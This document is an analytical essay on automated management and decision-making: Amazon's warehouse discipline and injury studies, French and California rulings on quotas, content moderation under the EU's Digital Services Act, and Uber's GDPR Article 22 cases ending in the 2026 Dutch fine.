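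There is some evidence of what happens when automatic warnings stop. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon paused its discipline for slowness and errors. An internal team noticed that warehouse managers then wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety. The pandemic may explain part of this increase, since it brought new safety rules that workers could break. But if a ban covered only automatic warnings, managers who have to meet targets would probably look for other ways to put pressure on workers.

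### Schedules and attendance balances

Scheduling software usually starts from a forecast. Suppose the depot expects 18,000 parcels on Friday and expects each packer to handle 60 an hour. It needs 300 hours of packing, or 40 shifts of seven and a half hours. The program can offer those shifts on workers' phones and add or withdraw some as orders come in. If the depot raises the expected rate to 75 an hour, it needs only 32 shifts, and eight people lose a day's pay without any instruction or warning.

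In retail and service jobs, such programs are replacing managers' discretion over rosters, according to an April 2026 analysis by the California Senate's labour committee. Amazon's French company used scanner data to plan work in advance and to move people between tasks during a shift. An offered shift resembles an offered ride. A worker who refuses the shift loses that day's wages and may suspect that she will also lose later offers.

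Missing a shift she has accepted is more serious. Many employers give each worker a balance of hours she may miss. The system deducts each hour of unexcused absence, and a worker who overdraws the balance can be fired. Amazon's American warehouse workers have such a balance, in the form of unpaid time off. In 2020 some Amazon analysts opposed a possible cut in this allowance from 40 hours to 26. They expected the cut to raise reported injuries by 25%, because tired and sore workers would have less chance to rest.

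A balance of hours treats workers consistently, and a worker can check it herself. It also protects her from a supervisor who excuses his friends. But it depends completely on its records. If nobody enters a hospital stay as approved leave, the system deducts the same hours as it would if she had skipped her shifts.

The best-known dismissal caused by a bad record happened in an office. The BBC reported in 2018 on a contractor named Diallo, whose story the California Senate's labour committee retells. His entry pass stopped working, the company's systems locked him out one after another, and he was eventually escorted from the building. His manager could do nothing. After three weeks the company worked out that his previous manager, who had recently been laid off, had never renewed his contract in a new computer system. Diallo got his job back but lost three weeks' pay. He felt that his colleagues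 had become distant, and he later moved to another job.

The software treated a missing entry as a decision to end Diallo's contract, and everyone he dealt with assumed that somebody had made that decision. No program had judged his work, so a ban that covered only scores and predictions would miss cases like his. Such cases are among the easiest to prevent, since somebody only had to ask his manager before the system cut him off.

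### France: the case against three indicators

The French data protection authority, CNIL, objected to the measurements themselves. It inspected Amazon France Logistique in November 2019 and fined the company €32 million in December 2023, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Two years later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the main part of that decision and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026).

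| Practice | Threshold | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" (scanning too fast) | Under 1.25 seconds after the previous scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Idle time | Ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Latency | Gaps of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all indicators for every worker | 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

CNIL objected most strongly to the demand for explanations, because recording such short gaps meant a worker might have to justify any interruption. By Darwall's standard of answerability, a worker who has to account for a two-minute pause is under tighter authority than one who answers for her week's output, even if no warning follows. CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough for planning, training and appraisal.

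The court looked more at how each indicator worked, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. It found that the "machine gun" alert didn't pressure anyone to work faster, because it was meant to catch mistakes by people who scanned suspiciously fast. The idle-time alert ignored short pauses. The court said the latency indicator applied only just before and after scheduled breaks. CNIL doesn't mention that limit in its own summary, which may partly explain why the two reached different conclusions.

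The court seems right about the fast-scan alert, which if anything encourages workers to slow down. Its reasoning on idle time is less convincing, because ten minutes is not long if the toilets are at the other end of a very large building. Amazon apparently thought it could relax the system somewhat, because after the original fine it said it would switch off the fast-scan signal and raise the idle threshold to 30 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. The ruling appears to allow it to return to ten minutes.

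CNIL accepted that supervisors could use live figures to help a struggling worker or move her to another task. Neither its decision nor the court's depended on whether a human acted on the data. The case therefore limits how long Amazon may keep records of its workers, but does little to restrict the instructions it may give them.

### Whether pace targets injure people

The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the American industry average. Amazon prefers to compare itself with a narrower category of warehouse, against which it looks better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of work pace, because Amazon's warehouses differ from others in many ways. Amazon's internal studies of its own operations provide more useful evidence.

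The largest study, Project Soteria, began in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen 40% below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, looking for the effects of 42 variables, including work rate, the weight people lifted and disciplinary warnings. Higher work rates were associated with more injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. Every 15 extra hours of available time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team concluded that the pause in speed-related discipline had helped to reduce injuries, and recommended keeping it.

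This evidence is suggestive, but it does not come from an experiment. Amazon stopped monitoring rates, paused the warnings and allowed unlimited unpaid leave in the same few weeks, during a pandemic, so it is hard to tell what effect each change had. Existing injuries may also help explain why risk doubled after a warning. Someone whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning for it and report the injury the following week. Austin Nichols, who worked on a later Amazon review, testified in 2023 that Soteria had not controlled properly for other causes, and disputed its conclusion about the pause.

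That review, by a group called Core AI, reached nearly the opposite result in 2022. Workers who handled 250 items an hour had injury rates almost half those of workers who handled 100. The group suggested that some people are both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". But it had data only on the rates people achieved, not the rates Amazon expected of them, and it could not follow a worker from one day to the next. It acknowledged that people who were already hurt might have slowed down before reporting the injury.

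The two studies partly answer different questions. Fast workers may well be healthier than slow ones in the same building, but that doesn't show that it is safe to make everyone work faster. The effect of raising targets is what matters for a law about them, and Core AI couldn't test it.

A third study, Project Elderwand, calculated an upper limit from the strain on a picker's lower back: 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. The average was 2,398, and at some sites people exceeded 3,000. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would lower the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. But the team may simply have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks, because going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut. Elsewhere the team estimated that each extra 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would prevent only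 3 or 4% of injuries.

Elderwand also proposed enforcing the limit with software that would track each picker and, if she was going too fast, stop giving her work until she had taken a break. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial and later said that, for technical reasons, the tool could not enforce the limit. Nobody appears to have tested whether the breaks reduced injuries. The proposal is awkward for anyone who wants to forbid software from directing people, because a compulsory break is also a direction, and a careless ban would forbid it along with compulsory rates.

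The most encouraging result came from a trial at one Washington warehouse in 2021. When pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different job, muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Their picking rate dropped from 300 an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the trial covered only one building for three months. The trial also changed the variety of the work as well as its pace.

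The link between pace and injury is more likely than not causal, given what is known about repetitive strain, but these studies don't show legislators what a safe rate would be. According to an internal report from August 2020, Amazon's leaders turned down Soteria's first recommendations and asked for others that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Because people made that choice with the analysis in front of them, a rule requiring a person to approve the pace would have changed nothing.

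### Quota laws

California's warehouse quota law, by contrast, restricts the quotas themselves, whether a program or a person sets them. According to the California Senate labour committee's summary, the law requires an employer to give each new employee a written description of every quota she must meet. The employer may not impose a quota that stops people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including a reasonable time to walk there) or complying with health and safety law. It also may not punish anyone for missing such a quota.

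The envelope-sealing job shows how this could work. At 600 an hour, a ten-minute trip to the toilet puts a worker 100 envelopes behind. If she makes two such trips in a shift and still has to reach 5,400, she must seal about 623 an hour the rest of the time. An inspector can do that sum and ask whether anyone can keep up that rate, without having to find out what a manager was thinking or how long he looked at a screen before he clicked.

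The approach doesn't cap the rate, so a punishing target can be lawful if it leaves time for breaks and breaches no safety rule. It also doesn't help workers who, like Diallo, lose their jobs because of a wrong record. California's legislators took up automated dismissals in a separate bill, SB 947, which was still before an Assembly committee in June 2026.

Employers can also dispute that they have quotas. Amazon said in 2022 that it was "a misconception" that it did, and in 2024 that it had no "fixed quotas". Senate staff saw expected rates on a whiteboard when they toured a warehouse in Maryland, and a worker gave them a photograph of another whiteboard. Amazon's wording is accurate in one respect, since its targets vary by building, job and season. A system that punishes the slowest 5% is even harder to fit into a quota law, because the employer can't write down on a worker's first day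 a number that depends on how fast her colleagues will work next week. If the law doesn't count a ranking as a quota, an employer can replace its numerical targets with a ranking and keep up the pressure on workers.

California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its warehouse quotas in June 2024. Amazon made that much profit in less than an hour and a half, on average, in 2023, based on the Senate committee's figure of $36.9 billion for the year. New York had enacted its own quota law in December 2022, and by July 2024 Amazon was disputing with the states what counts as a quota.

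## Content moderation: automated rule over moderators and over users

Content moderators judge whether posts break a social media company's rules. Like warehouse workers, they have targets for speed and errors, but they process other people's speech. Software makes many of the same judgements without them, and it can remove a post or close an account before anyone has looked at it. Moderation therefore puts both moderators and users under some degree of automated control, and their interests can conflict. For example, if the law entitles users to a human reviewer, more people will have to work to a moderator's targets.

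### The moderator's queue

Platforms often hand moderation to outside contractors. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, interviewed moderators in India who checked posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East after users or an algorithm had flagged them. Each moderator routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item without breaks. An Amazon worker sealing an envelope every six seconds has less time, but moderators have to interpret each item, including whether it is a joke. They also had to apply long guidelines, which platforms often treat as trade secrets.

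Chatterjee watched over screen-sharing how moderators coped. They picked the items they could judge fastest and left the complicated ones waiting. On some platforms it took two steps to remove a post and four to make it less visible, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that delete flagged words, because that was quicker than assessing posts themselves. The target and the number of steps made them stricter with users, though nobody had told them to be.

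Supervisors may have little power to relax the pace. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the field's professional association, explains that companies track how long each review takes and what percentage of cases exceed a target time. They usually write those targets into service-level agreements. A contractor that has promised a platform a certain speed can't easily let a moderator spend five minutes on a difficult post.

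Speed targets alone would reward careless work, so employers commonly score accuracy too. An auditor re-checks a sample of a moderator's decisions, and her score is the percentage on which the two agree. If the auditor checks 50 decisions a week and the employer expects 95%, the moderator can have at most two disagreements, because a third would lower her score to 94%. Even if she agrees with the auditor 97% of the time in the long run, chance alone will put her below the target in nearly one week out of five. A larger sample would reduce this problem but take more of the auditors' time.

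The score also measures agreement with the auditor rather than correctness. When a post is ambiguous, a moderator who wants to protect her score has to guess what the auditor would say instead of relying on her own opinion. This is close to Raz's idea of an authority whose judgement replaces a person's own reasons. But the authority belongs mostly to the auditor and the employer, even if software selects the sample and calculates the score.

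There is far less public evidence about what happens after a low score than about Amazon's warnings. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) blames a culture of secrecy, often enforced through non-disclosure agreements that threaten workers with harsh penalties. It recommends that companies explain targets clearly and let moderators query them, which suggests that many moderators now get neither. After lawsuits in Kenya, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved its African moderators to Ghana, where the Bureau says conditions are worse.

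Participants in the interview study *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described contractors with strict production quotas, fairly low wages and little job security. A contractor may treat a falling score as a threat to her job even if no written rule makes it one. Participants also complained that outsourcing separates moderation from the teams it most needs to work with. A moderator who thinks an auditor has misread a policy may therefore be unable to ask whoever wrote it.

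A ban on AI authority would probably do little for these workers, since people choose their targets and audit their answers. A quota law like California's might help more if it applied to them. But many may lose the work entirely. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 update, according to Social Media Today. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. The company had earlier outlined plans to replace human moderators with AI systems, according to the same outlet.

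### How often software decides alone

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Over a recent 180-day period, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Neither figure is a good measure of moderation on social media, because most entries come from Google Shopping, as the analyst Maynard points out, and nearly all of those concern product listings.

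Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, looked only at the eight largest social media platforms, which made 630 million of the decisions reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although Meta's separate transparency reports describe extensive automation. X reported that nearly all of its decisions were manual and made on the day the post appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. A single percentage for social media would therefore average numbers that don't measure the same thing.

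TikTok's own figures are the most usable. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It also says that people who checked its automated decisions from the previous half-year found 97.6% of them correct, according to Social Media Today.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, so even if the total were only 200 billion, that rate would allow for almost 200 million mistakes. A user whose post has disappeared would learn more from the share of removals that were wrong. Meta reports a precision of 96% for Facebook's automated moderation, meaning that 96 of every 100 items the system identified as violations were violations. If that rate held for all 172 million actions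 that Facebook reported taking on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, about 6.9 million were mistakes.

### The account closures of 2025

For several months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Instagram or Facebook accounts, often after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

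Yassmine Boussihmed had spent five years building an Instagram profile for her dress shop in Eindhoven. When Meta banned it, she lost more than 5,000 followers and some of her clients. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access to his private Facebook support groups for 12 days because of a supposed breach of cybersecurity rules.

Human review didn't always help. In May, Instagram banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, under its child exploitation policy. His appeal took a month, and the BBC understood that a human moderator reviewed the case again in June and upheld the ban. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. Facebook restored his account two days later, but his Instagram account remained banned. Nobody has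 said what information the moderator had in June or how long they spent on the case, though at the pace Chatterjee observed, 19 seconds would have been enough to meet the target.

Meta acknowledged in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. It often reversed bans after the BBC raised them, and it didn't comment on users' claim that AI had decided both the bans and the appeals. According to BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*, a South Korean lawmaker said Meta's Korean office had described a global crackdown on sexual content involving children. That could explain why so many of the accusations were similar. The number of wrongful bans is still unknown, because some of the people who complained had presumably broken the rules.

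A year later the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, decided its first case about a permanent account closure. The Board's decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), describes how Meta counts strikes. A violation can add a strike, which expires after a year, and Meta disables accounts that reach a certain number. This resembles the depot's rule about three weeks below 60, except that Meta has a separate threshold for severe violations. More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters believed no human had reviewed either their ban or their appeal.

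The case itself involved the opposite problem, a delay in acting on threats. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had given the account numerous strikes for other posts but acted on these threats only after the journalist made two rounds of complaints to Meta employees she knew. The Board agreed with the ban, but it wanted Meta to let users explain their appeals in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

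### Automation first, a person on complaint

The GDPR's Article 22 forbids some automated decisions, but the DSA allows software to remove a post or suspend an account at once and protects the user afterwards. The DSA's Article 17 requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons that gives specific grounds, cites the law or the platform's own terms, and discloses any use of automation. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

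"Under the supervision" is a weak phrase. A platform might have software draft an answer to every complaint and an employee approve the drafts in batches, and a user would struggle to tell this from a real review. The reasons platforms give can also be vague, and mostly cite their terms without identifying the provision, according to earlier research summarised by Trujillo and colleagues. None of the banned users in the BBC's cases learned which post had broken the rules, including Boussihmed, who lives in the Netherlands, where the DSA applies. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to let users challenge decisions effectively, as reported in EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

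Even so, complaints often succeed. The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), Maynard's tally of platforms' reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies.

| Kind of appeal | Decisions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
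| Complaints to platforms since the DSA took effect (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to very large platforms, July–December 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside review with the content available, April 2025–March 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe) | about 2,900 | 59% |
| Account suspensions within that outside review (Appeals Centre Europe) | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These percentages are not error rates, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. The second row also includes marketplaces, where sellers often win. Among social platforms, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided, Instagram 39.9% and Facebook 30.1%. YouTube reversed only 9.6%, but Maynard's total of 7 million YouTube complaints probably includes complaints about advertisements. A Danish government study implies a total of about 400,000 for the same six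 months.

TikTok's reversals are hard to reconcile with its claim of 97.6% accuracy. It reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. If 2.4% of those were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes. But it reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times, even though most users never complain. Some of those complaints may concern other decisions, such as refusals to remove a post that someone had reported. TikTok may also restore posts that its checkers would have counted as correctly removed. In either case, 97.6% accuracy does not mean a 2.4% chance that TikTok will reverse a decision.

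Outside review has a different weakness in that it depends on platforms to cooperate. Maynard found that 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in that half-year went against the platform. That figure doesn't measure how often moderation was wrong, because Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the content, as it did in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions. People who had lost their accounts fared worst. More than 5,000 of their requests were eligible, but platforms supplied the content in so few cases that the centre could review fewer than 150 suspensions. Its decisions took 65 days on average, so a shop owner who depends on Instagram for customers could lose two months of business and then receive a ruling that Meta need not follow.

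### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose the EU instead required a person to approve every restriction before it took effect. At one minute per decision, a reviewer who never took a break could review 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. The eight social platforms made 630 million decisions over 184 days, or 3.4 million a day, so they would need about 7,100 reviewers on duty every day. If each reviewer worked 220 days a year, the platforms would have to employ about 11,800. The table uses the same method for other volumes and review times.

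| What a person would check | Cases a day | Time per case | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision in the EU database | 21.1 million | 1 minute | 44,000 |
| Decisions by the eight social platforms | 3.4 million | 1 minute | 7,100 |
| The same decisions, at the Indian moderators' pace | 3.4 million | 19 seconds | 2,300 |
| The same decisions, with more time | 3.4 million | 10 minutes | 71,000 |
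| Only complaints to those platforms | 172,000 | 10 minutes | 3,600 |

For social media alone, the one-minute rule is more feasible than it first sounds, because TikTok, Meta and YouTube together reported roughly 15,700 moderators in their EU reports for 2025 and 2026. But those moderators already have work, including checking reported posts that they decide to leave up, which never appear in the database. Some of Meta's also moderate content from outside the EU. The database may also undercount decisions, because it has 630 million of all kinds, while the platforms' own reports list about 794 million actions on their own initiative alone. The higher figure would require about 9,000 reviewers on duty.

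Moderators would also have to understand the language of the posts. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), the Danish study, found that Meta had 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators for Facebook and Instagram but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. If a person had to review each post before it was removed, a threat in Maltese might stay online until Meta's one Maltese-speaking moderator was available.

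The time allowed for each decision matters more than the number of reviewers. Platforms could satisfy the rule with 2,300 reviewers working at the pace Chatterjee observed, but users would gain very little. Allowing ten minutes per decision would give reviewers time to read the surrounding conversation, but it would require 71,000 of them. Every post, including pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, would also stay up until someone reviewed it.

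Reviewing only the complaints would take far fewer reviewers. The Danish study's monthly figures add up to about 5.3 million complaints across the eight platforms. Giving each complaint ten minutes would take 3,600 reviewers, about half as many as giving every decision one minute. This is the best argument for the DSA's approach, provided that platforms do spend ten minutes on each complaint. The approach doesn't help people who don't complain, and it can't undo the 12 days Edmonstone went without a support group.

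Dismissals are rare enough to allow a different rule. Amazon dismissed about 300 workers in Baltimore over more than a year, and spending an hour on each case before deciding would have taken one manager less than eight weeks. Spending an hour on every social media decision would take about 428,000 reviewers on duty each day. Losing a job also harms a worker far more than losing a comment harms most users, so an employer has less excuse for deciding first and checking later. If lawmakers applied the same wording to both, platforms would have a strong incentive to make the review a formality, and employers could then cite the platforms' version as the accepted standard.

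Account closures fall somewhere between the two. The Danish study found that restrictions on users' access make up between 53% and 92% of the actions taken by Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. For Meta's two platforms, that implies at least 120 million restrictions in six months. Many of the accounts were probably fake, since Meta (2026) reports acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. If a person had to approve every closure, reviewers might spend most of their time on fake accounts.

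A narrower rule could require a person to decide whether a platform permanently closes an account more than a year old, while still letting software freeze the account for a few days. It would have covered Boussihmed's shop profile and many of the accounts that hold years of photographs and contacts. The reviewer would need to see the post in question, hear the user's explanation and have enough time to consider both. Ryan apparently got a human review in June but stayed banned until the end of July.

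## Uber's account closures: enforcing Europe's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires human involvement before a serious decision takes effect, whereas the Digital Services Act requires it only after a complaint. Because Article 22 binds banks and welfare offices as well as employers, it is the closest European law comes to a general ban on automated authority. Uber drivers have been bringing court cases under it since 2020, and much in those cases has depended on what the company could prove about its human reviewers.

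### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Profiling means using someone's data to evaluate them or predict what they will do. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) splits the rule into three required conditions: there is a decision, no human took a meaningful part in it, and its effects are serious. The depot's automatic email meets all three. The program turns packing records into a score, the threshold of 60 turns the score into a decision, and the decision ends a contract, which is a legal effect. If only the packer sees her score, there is no decision and Article 22 doesn't apply.

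"Similarly significant" is the vaguest of the conditions. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Losing access to an app that provides most of a driver's income is at least as serious as either. A single low fare probably isn't, which is one difficulty with the drivers' claim over pay. A packer who doesn't get Friday's shift falls somewhere in between, and the regulation sets no minimum loss in euros or hours. An instruction to fetch the next parcel would almost never qualify, no matter how many she gets in a day. Article 22 therefore covers dismissal and more serious discipline, but not most direction of work.

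Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2017, an employer can't escape the rule just by having someone click "approve", though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement must be meaningful rather than token, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes wouldn't meet that standard.

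The regulators also read Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions, so a company that makes them breaks the law even if nobody complains. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" these decisions, could also mean that a company may make them until somebody objects. The regulators' reading matters a great deal to workers, because a packer dismissed by email usually can't tell whether anyone looked at her case first.

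The idea of banning solely automated decisions is much older than gig work. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in any decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour. A European directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept it.

### When software may decide alone

Article 22 has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

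Consent is a poor basis for an employer, because European regulators generally doubt that employees consent freely when refusing the boss can be risky. Legal authorisation requires a law from parliament, and that law must protect the people it affects. A company like Uber has the best chance of using the contract exception. The depot could argue that it can't run its employment contracts without the automatic email, but a manager could make the same decision, so the automation isn't necessary on the regulators' strict reading.

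An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. These safeguards are useful, but they apply only after the decision and only for people who ask. Under the contract exception, a packer could lose her job before any human considered her case, whereas the ban requires a human decision first. The scope of that exception therefore matters about as much as the ban itself.

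Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about its logic. According to Rijo, people mostly discover such decisions by asking for a copy of their data, and the drivers' cases began in much the same way.

### Two employees in Kraków

In 2020 four drivers from Britain and Portugal took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had told one London driver that its systems had detected irregular trips associated with fraud. The drivers denied committing fraud and argued that their dismissals had been automated.

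Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious accounts. It said a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two team members had to agree before the company closed an account permanently. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and held that the closures were not solely automated. Uber did block drivers automatically while it investigated, but the court thought a temporary block had no lasting effect and so was not significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

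A few weeks earlier, the same court had issued a default judgment ordering Uber to reinstate six other drivers. Uber had not taken part in the case, and said it had not known about it, so nobody had tested the drivers' account. Although the court appeared to reach the opposite result, that judgment is therefore weak evidence about how Uber made its decisions.

Drivers did better in a parallel case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. Ola's system could deduct money from a driver's earnings for rides it judged invalid. The court found that these deductions affected drivers significantly and that no human took part in them, so it did not have to judge the quality of any human review. Article 22 can therefore cover penalties short of dismissal.

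The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the Kraków team's part in the decisions to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. Without such evidence, the court treated the closures as solely automated. In the Ola case, decided at the same time, the court required the company to disclose more about its automated decisions, including the scores it used to estimate how likely a driver was to be committing fraud.

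The two courts looked at the same team and disagreed mainly about proof. The district court accepted a plausible procedure as sufficient proof, while the appeal court wanted evidence that people with suitable knowledge had used it to examine these drivers' cases. The appeal court's approach is better, because any company can write a procedure that requires two employees to agree. If both employees look at the same fraud alert, with no information from the driver, the second employee's agreement adds little.

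Uber could have strengthened its defence with ordinary records of which files the two employees opened, how long they spent on them and what they wrote down. As in Baltimore, the override rate would have helped too, although a low rate could also mean that the alarm was very accurate. The ruling establishes only that Uber failed to show that the reviewers took care.

Winning their case did not get the drivers their work back. The court ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers adequate information and ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated daily penalties. The sum was large for two people, but it penalized Uber for withholding an explanation, not for letting software dismiss them.

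### The fine of August 2026

Three years later, in a separate case, a regulator fined Uber for the automated decisions themselves. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection regulator on behalf of drivers there. The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000.

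The case covers 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. The regulator found that this broke the ban on solely automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the practice. It also says Uber has since stopped both violations.

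Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems flagged drivers for possible fraud when they seemed to have taken needless detours to raise the fare, or to have accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Either pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who never turned up, which a person might have discovered by asking the driver.

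The finding by CNIL, the French regulator, differs from the appeal court's. *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL's account, attributes the violation to "the complete absence of human intervention". It lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent closures for low ratings, but not permanent closures for fraud, which the Kraków team was supposed to review. The courts and the regulator were therefore mostly judging different decisions.

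| Decision about a driver | Human review beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure for suspected fraud | Two employees, according to Uber | Outside Article 22 (District Court, 2021); solely automated (Court of Appeal, 2023) |
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | None | Not significant enough (District Court, 2021); unlawful (Dutch regulator, 2026) |
| Temporary suspension for low ratings | None | Unlawful (Dutch regulator, 2026) |
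| Permanent closure for low ratings | None, according to the regulator; Uber disputes this | Unlawful (Dutch regulator, 2026) |

The biggest penalty under Article 22 is thus for the simplest kind of violation, in which nobody reviewed the decision. It gives other companies a strong reason to add a person to the process, but little guidance on how much that person has to do. The 2023 judgment is still more useful on that question.

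The regulator took a stricter view of temporary suspensions than the district court had in 2021. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objected that drivers suddenly lost their income. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," she said (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber says such suspensions were usually brief, but a driver suspended on a Friday evening can lose the best-paid hours of her week, and she may have rent or a car loan to pay.

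There is a reasonable case for letting software freeze an account at once, since a real fraudster can keep cheating while the file waits for review. That argument isn't very strong for the conduct in this case, because an unnecessary detour costs a passenger a few euros, which Uber can refund. Uber could have let the driver keep working for an hour or two until somebody had checked. If a driver is accused of violence, a passenger might be in danger, so a ban should probably allow an immediate but very short suspension.

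Nobody has published the total number of drivers affected. The 171 French drivers the regulator mentions are only those who complained. Uber says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings in 2021, and that the small number makes the fine disproportionate. The fine does come to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it leaves out every suspension for suspected fraud.

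The small number of cases also weakens Uber's position because, as with Amazon's dismissals in Baltimore, people could have examined them. One employee spending an hour on each of the 126 would have needed a little over three weeks.

European regulators base such fines on a company's size, up to a maximum of 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, according to Rijo, so the fine comes to about 1.85% of turnover, or slightly less than a week's revenue. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data to the United States.

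Uber has appealed, and under Dutch law it doesn't have to pay the fine while the appeal is pending. Part of its defence is that the regulator examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to a company statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Ending the policies may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it doesn't make them lawful.

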